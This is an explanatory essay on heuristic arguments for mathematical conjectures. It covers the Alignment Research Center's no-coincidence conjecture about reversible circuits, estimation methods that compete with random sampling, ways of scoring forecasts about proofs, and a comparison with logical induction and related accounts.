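A heuristic argument estimates whether a statement is true, and the estimate doesn't depend on whether the statement has a proof. The calculation that Antihydra almost certainly never halts is an example. If Conway was right that some simple statements are true but unprovable, a heuristic argument could still make us confident in them, but it would not help us decide whether to look for a proof. Heuristic arguments that count possible counterexamples also don't work for the continuum hypothesis, which has none to count.

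Christiano and colleagues want an algorithm that takes a statement and any set of heuristic arguments about it and returns a best guess. The algorithm should respect proofs, ignore repeated arguments and presume independence unless an argument gives evidence of a connection. They know of no algorithm with all the properties they want. Even a good algorithm's guesses would sometimes become less accurate as it received more information. Suppose three unknown numbers are each 1 or −1, so that the best guess for their sum is 0. A proof that the first is 1 raises the guess to 1, but if the other two are −1, the sum is −1 and the old guess was closer.

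### The no-coincidence conjecture

The argument about cubes failed for a reason that mathematicians could find. Timothy Gowers has proposed that every apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, for example, he would expect an explanation, though not necessarily a proof. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* gives a version of this proposal that is precise enough to be true or false.

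It concerns reversible circuits, which turn each string of 3n bits into a different string of 3n bits. A circuit is *surprising* if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. For n = 10 there are about a million such inputs, and each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing such an output. We would expect about 1,024 of them to do so, and the chance that none does is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits are still surprising. For example, the circuit that flips every bit is surprising, but its simple structure explains why.

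The *no-coincidence conjecture* is that some polynomial-time program can check explanations of this sort. The program must accept at least one polynomial-length explanation for each surprising circuit, and no explanation for 99% of random circuits. It may therefore accept explanations for a few circuits that are not surprising. If it had to reject every explanation for such circuits, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists do not believe.

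The conjecture has no known proof or refutation. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) derives stronger versions from it with an extra assumption, but a commenter saw no reason why the assumption should hold. The Alignment Research Center thinks that the conjecture, if true, is probably independent of ZFC, because a proof would have to show that no circuit is surprising by pure luck. It still thinks researchers could realistically find a program that very likely does what the conjecture requires. We could then have good reasons to believe the conjecture even while having good reasons not to look for a proof in ZFC.

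The Center, which hopes to predict the behaviour of neural networks in this way, has since turned to estimates that can compete with random sampling. Suppose we want to know what share of the numbers up to 2³⁰ have an even number of prime factors. We check 1,000 of them at random and 520 do, so sampling gives an estimate of 52%. The Center's method starts by presuming 50% and treats the numbers as unrelated, so the 1,000 results don't affect its estimate for the rest, and the overall estimate barely changes. If the true share were 52%, the method would need an argument that explains why in order to reach that figure.

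The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) reports a method of this kind that matches sampling on some random problems, including estimating the share of assignments that satisfy a random formula made of clauses. Structured problems are harder, and according to the Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, it does not yet fully understand any non-trivial case that requires finding hidden structure and using it to correct an estimate. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano considers it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations, but he gives less than even odds that finding the explanations is not much harder than finding the phenomena.

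### Scoring forecasts about conjectures

Christiano and colleagues looked at a random sample of Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory. They estimated that, for more than 75% of the problems, they could find a heuristic argument that convinced them. They warn against taking the figure too seriously because they were judging their own arguments. The figure also does not measure how often such arguments are right.

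Measuring that requires forecasts that someone can later score, such as "Someone will prove this conjecture by the end of 2030." The forecasters who expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2035 were wrong by nine years. Squared error also gives a score for forecasts on a whole list of problems. Someone who had given each of OpenAI's 4,000 problems a 9% chance, the actual rate of success or progress, would have had a mean squared error of about 0.08. They could have done better only by telling the easier problems from the harder ones.

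The claim "This conjecture has a proof in ZFC" has no such date. A forecaster who was certain that ZFC can settle every open question about whole numbers could be wrong about many of them and still have a perfect record, because it is so hard to prove that these questions are independent of ZFC.

### Early guarantees, independent sentences and cost

| Account | Guarantee at a finite time | Independent sentences | Cost |
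|---|---|---|---|
| Logical induction | None for the price on a given day | Price settles strictly between 0 and 1 | Computable, but far too slow to use |
| Bounded inductive rationality | A limit on overestimation, in the auction version | No view on their truth, but learns how often searches pay off | Slightly more than the hypotheses it tests |
| Optimal estimators | None for a given size | An estimate only as members of a class | Polynomial time, sometimes with advice that nobody can compute |
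| Heuristic arguments | An estimate at once, with no limit on its error | Estimates truth, whether or not there is a proof | Often a short calculation by hand, but no general algorithm |

The resource requirements in the table are not directly comparable. A polynomial-time estimator may take little computation to run but be impossible to find, while a heuristic argument requires a person who can think of it. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that the theory of logical induction gives no usable estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task.

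Today, a heuristic argument is the only way to get a probability for a particular conjecture about whole numbers, and people have to judge informally how likely it is that the argument leaves out a connection. Logical induction could in principle help with that judgment. Christiano and colleagues expect that a logical inductor would not recognise good heuristic arguments at first, but would learn to rely on them after enough of their predictions came true.
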